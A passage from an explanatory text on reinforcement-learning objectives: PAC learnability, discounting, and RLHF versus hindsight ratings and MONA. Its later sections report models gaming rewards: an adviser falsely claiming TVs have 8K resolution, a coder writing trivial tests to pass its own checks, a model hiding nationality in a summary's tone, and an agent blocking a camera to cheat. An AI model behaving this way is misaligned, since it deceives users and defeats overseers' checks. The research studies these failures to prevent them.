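Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on the example, with *x* between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as *x* fell. The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment, so an algorithm can still do well in a particular one.

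*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gets around the theorem by giving the learner one more number, the *ε-recurrence time*. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of such a set twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such value over all policies that depend only on the current state. The algorithm explores because it treats every action it has tried too rarely as if it led to certain success. It finds a near-optimal policy with a number of samples polynomial in the recurrence time and the usual quantities. In the example above, a small *x* makes the recurrence time long.

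Another option is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that an objective can be learned from finitely many samples if it is *uniformly continuous*, meaning that for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two traces that agree on their first H steps have values within ε of each other. Discounted totals of bounded rewards satisfy this. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, everything after step 50 changes the total by at most about 0.05. Discounting therefore makes the objective learnable, but it also lets an agent gain from delay.

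Without a deadline, undoing the discount removes this property. Two traces can agree for a thousand steps and then differ in whether Ana pays or cancels, which changes the total by 2. Yang and colleagues note that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so losing the property removes the guarantee but does not prove that learning is impossible.

We can also settle for a guarantee in the limit. Every ω-regular requirement can be reduced to reaching a target, and the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues maximizes the probability of doing so. In stage *k* it assumes that no transition has a probability between 0 and 1/2ᵏ, and aims for an error of at most 1/2ᵏ with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the assumption becomes true, and the permitted error becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so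 with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy the algorithm returns is therefore optimal, but that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so the agent cannot tell when it has reached it.

That algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, but Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, do without such a model. They use ordinary Q-learning with no discount, and fix the value of target states at 1 and of all other final states at 0. Convergence proofs normally rely on the discount, but theirs relies on the expected time until the run ends. They prove that the algorithm converges to the best achievable probabilities of reaching a target if the agent cannot postpone the end of a run forever. An order desk that can leave cancellation requests pending forever does not meet this condition. Such MDPs must first be transformed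 by merging each region in which the agent could stay forever into a single state.

### Why a rewarded label is no longer auxiliary

A variable is auxiliary if hiding it gives back the original set of visible traces. A label on each order is auxiliary, and so is a reward computed from the label, as long as the policy stays fixed, but training changes the policy. Suppose the agent used to accept every order, and after training on the label it declines customers who have cancelled before. The trace in which it accepts Ana's order for a desk at step 4 no longer occurs, and hiding the label does not bring it back. The MDP still permits that trace because it permits every policy, but the MDP combined with the trained agent does not.

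This also applies to rewards based on the past, but mistakes about the future are harder to avoid. A proof can discard a run with a wrong prediction, but in training the agent gets a reward based on the wrong label and learns from it. An estimate that was accurate for the old policy can be wrong for the new one, as with late shipping. And if the agent can influence whoever makes the estimate, training encourages it to do so.

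### Ratings before and after the outcome

Language models provide evidence of this last effect. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the model learns to get higher ratings. If the answer is advice, someone who rates it at the end of the conversation is partly estimating how things will turn out, and the model has just shaped that person's beliefs.

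Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare this with ratings that people give after seeing an outcome. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what the user does with the advice, uses a language model as a *world model* to simulate the result, and only then asks for a rating. The world model determines the facts without access to the conversation, so although it may get them wrong, the adviser cannot gain by distorting them.

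In the main task, set in a shop, the adviser could see the features of three products, while the customer could see only what the adviser said about them. Buying a product that failed the customer's requirement had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The advisers were Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters played both the customer and the world. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

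With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the adviser claimed that two televisions had the required 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained models on 200 people, who rated the adviser from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

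| | Immediate ratings (RLHF) | Hindsight ratings (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings collected before the outcome hardly differ, so a designer who had only those would have found nothing wrong with the first model. But the shop is an easy case for waiting, because the outcome is a single fact that appears right after the purchase and the adviser cannot tamper with it.

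### Approving steps without waiting

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make the opposite choice in *MONA* because they are concerned with agents that can influence how outcomes are measured. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and not on what actually happens later. The late-shipping problem does not arise in the same way because shipping is a separate step with its own approval.

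They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both:

- A Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code. The reward for the code depends mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passes. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. It got high rewards, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests than the code of the model trained with MONA.
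- The same kind of model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. In the data, nationality predicts the "correct" decision perfectly and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA it did not.
- In a grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. With a long planning horizon, the agent blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes. With a horizon of one step, it does the task as intended.

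Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues bears on the choice between waiting and estimating. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's approval of the summary with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. Training was still myopic, but the model again learned to pass on the nationality because doing so improved the frozen model's result. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences.

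They also discuss RLHS, and argue that hindsight feedback reduces flattery within a single answer but encourages schemes that take several steps. For future superhuman models, they consider it safer to use foresight and deal with flattery in other ways. The two sets of results are compatible, because the simulated outcome in the shop measured what the customer wanted more reliably than the customer's prediction did, while the outcome measure in the loan task itself rewarded the use of nationality. Waiting helps if the agent can influence the prediction more easily than the measurement of the outcome, and hurts if the measurement is easier to influence.

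Under MONA, an agent may never learn a good plan that no one understands, because the overseer will not approve it. The agent can also still mislead the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

The method also needs someone to supply the estimates. In Camera Dropbox, they came from the value function of a policy that already did the task as intended. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to learn them instead. One model predicted the probability of intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two.

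| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data published with the original work, and the last comes from Heath's own runs. The agent in the last row mostly failed to do anything useful, so its clean record is little evidence of safety. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes the failure to too little optimization.
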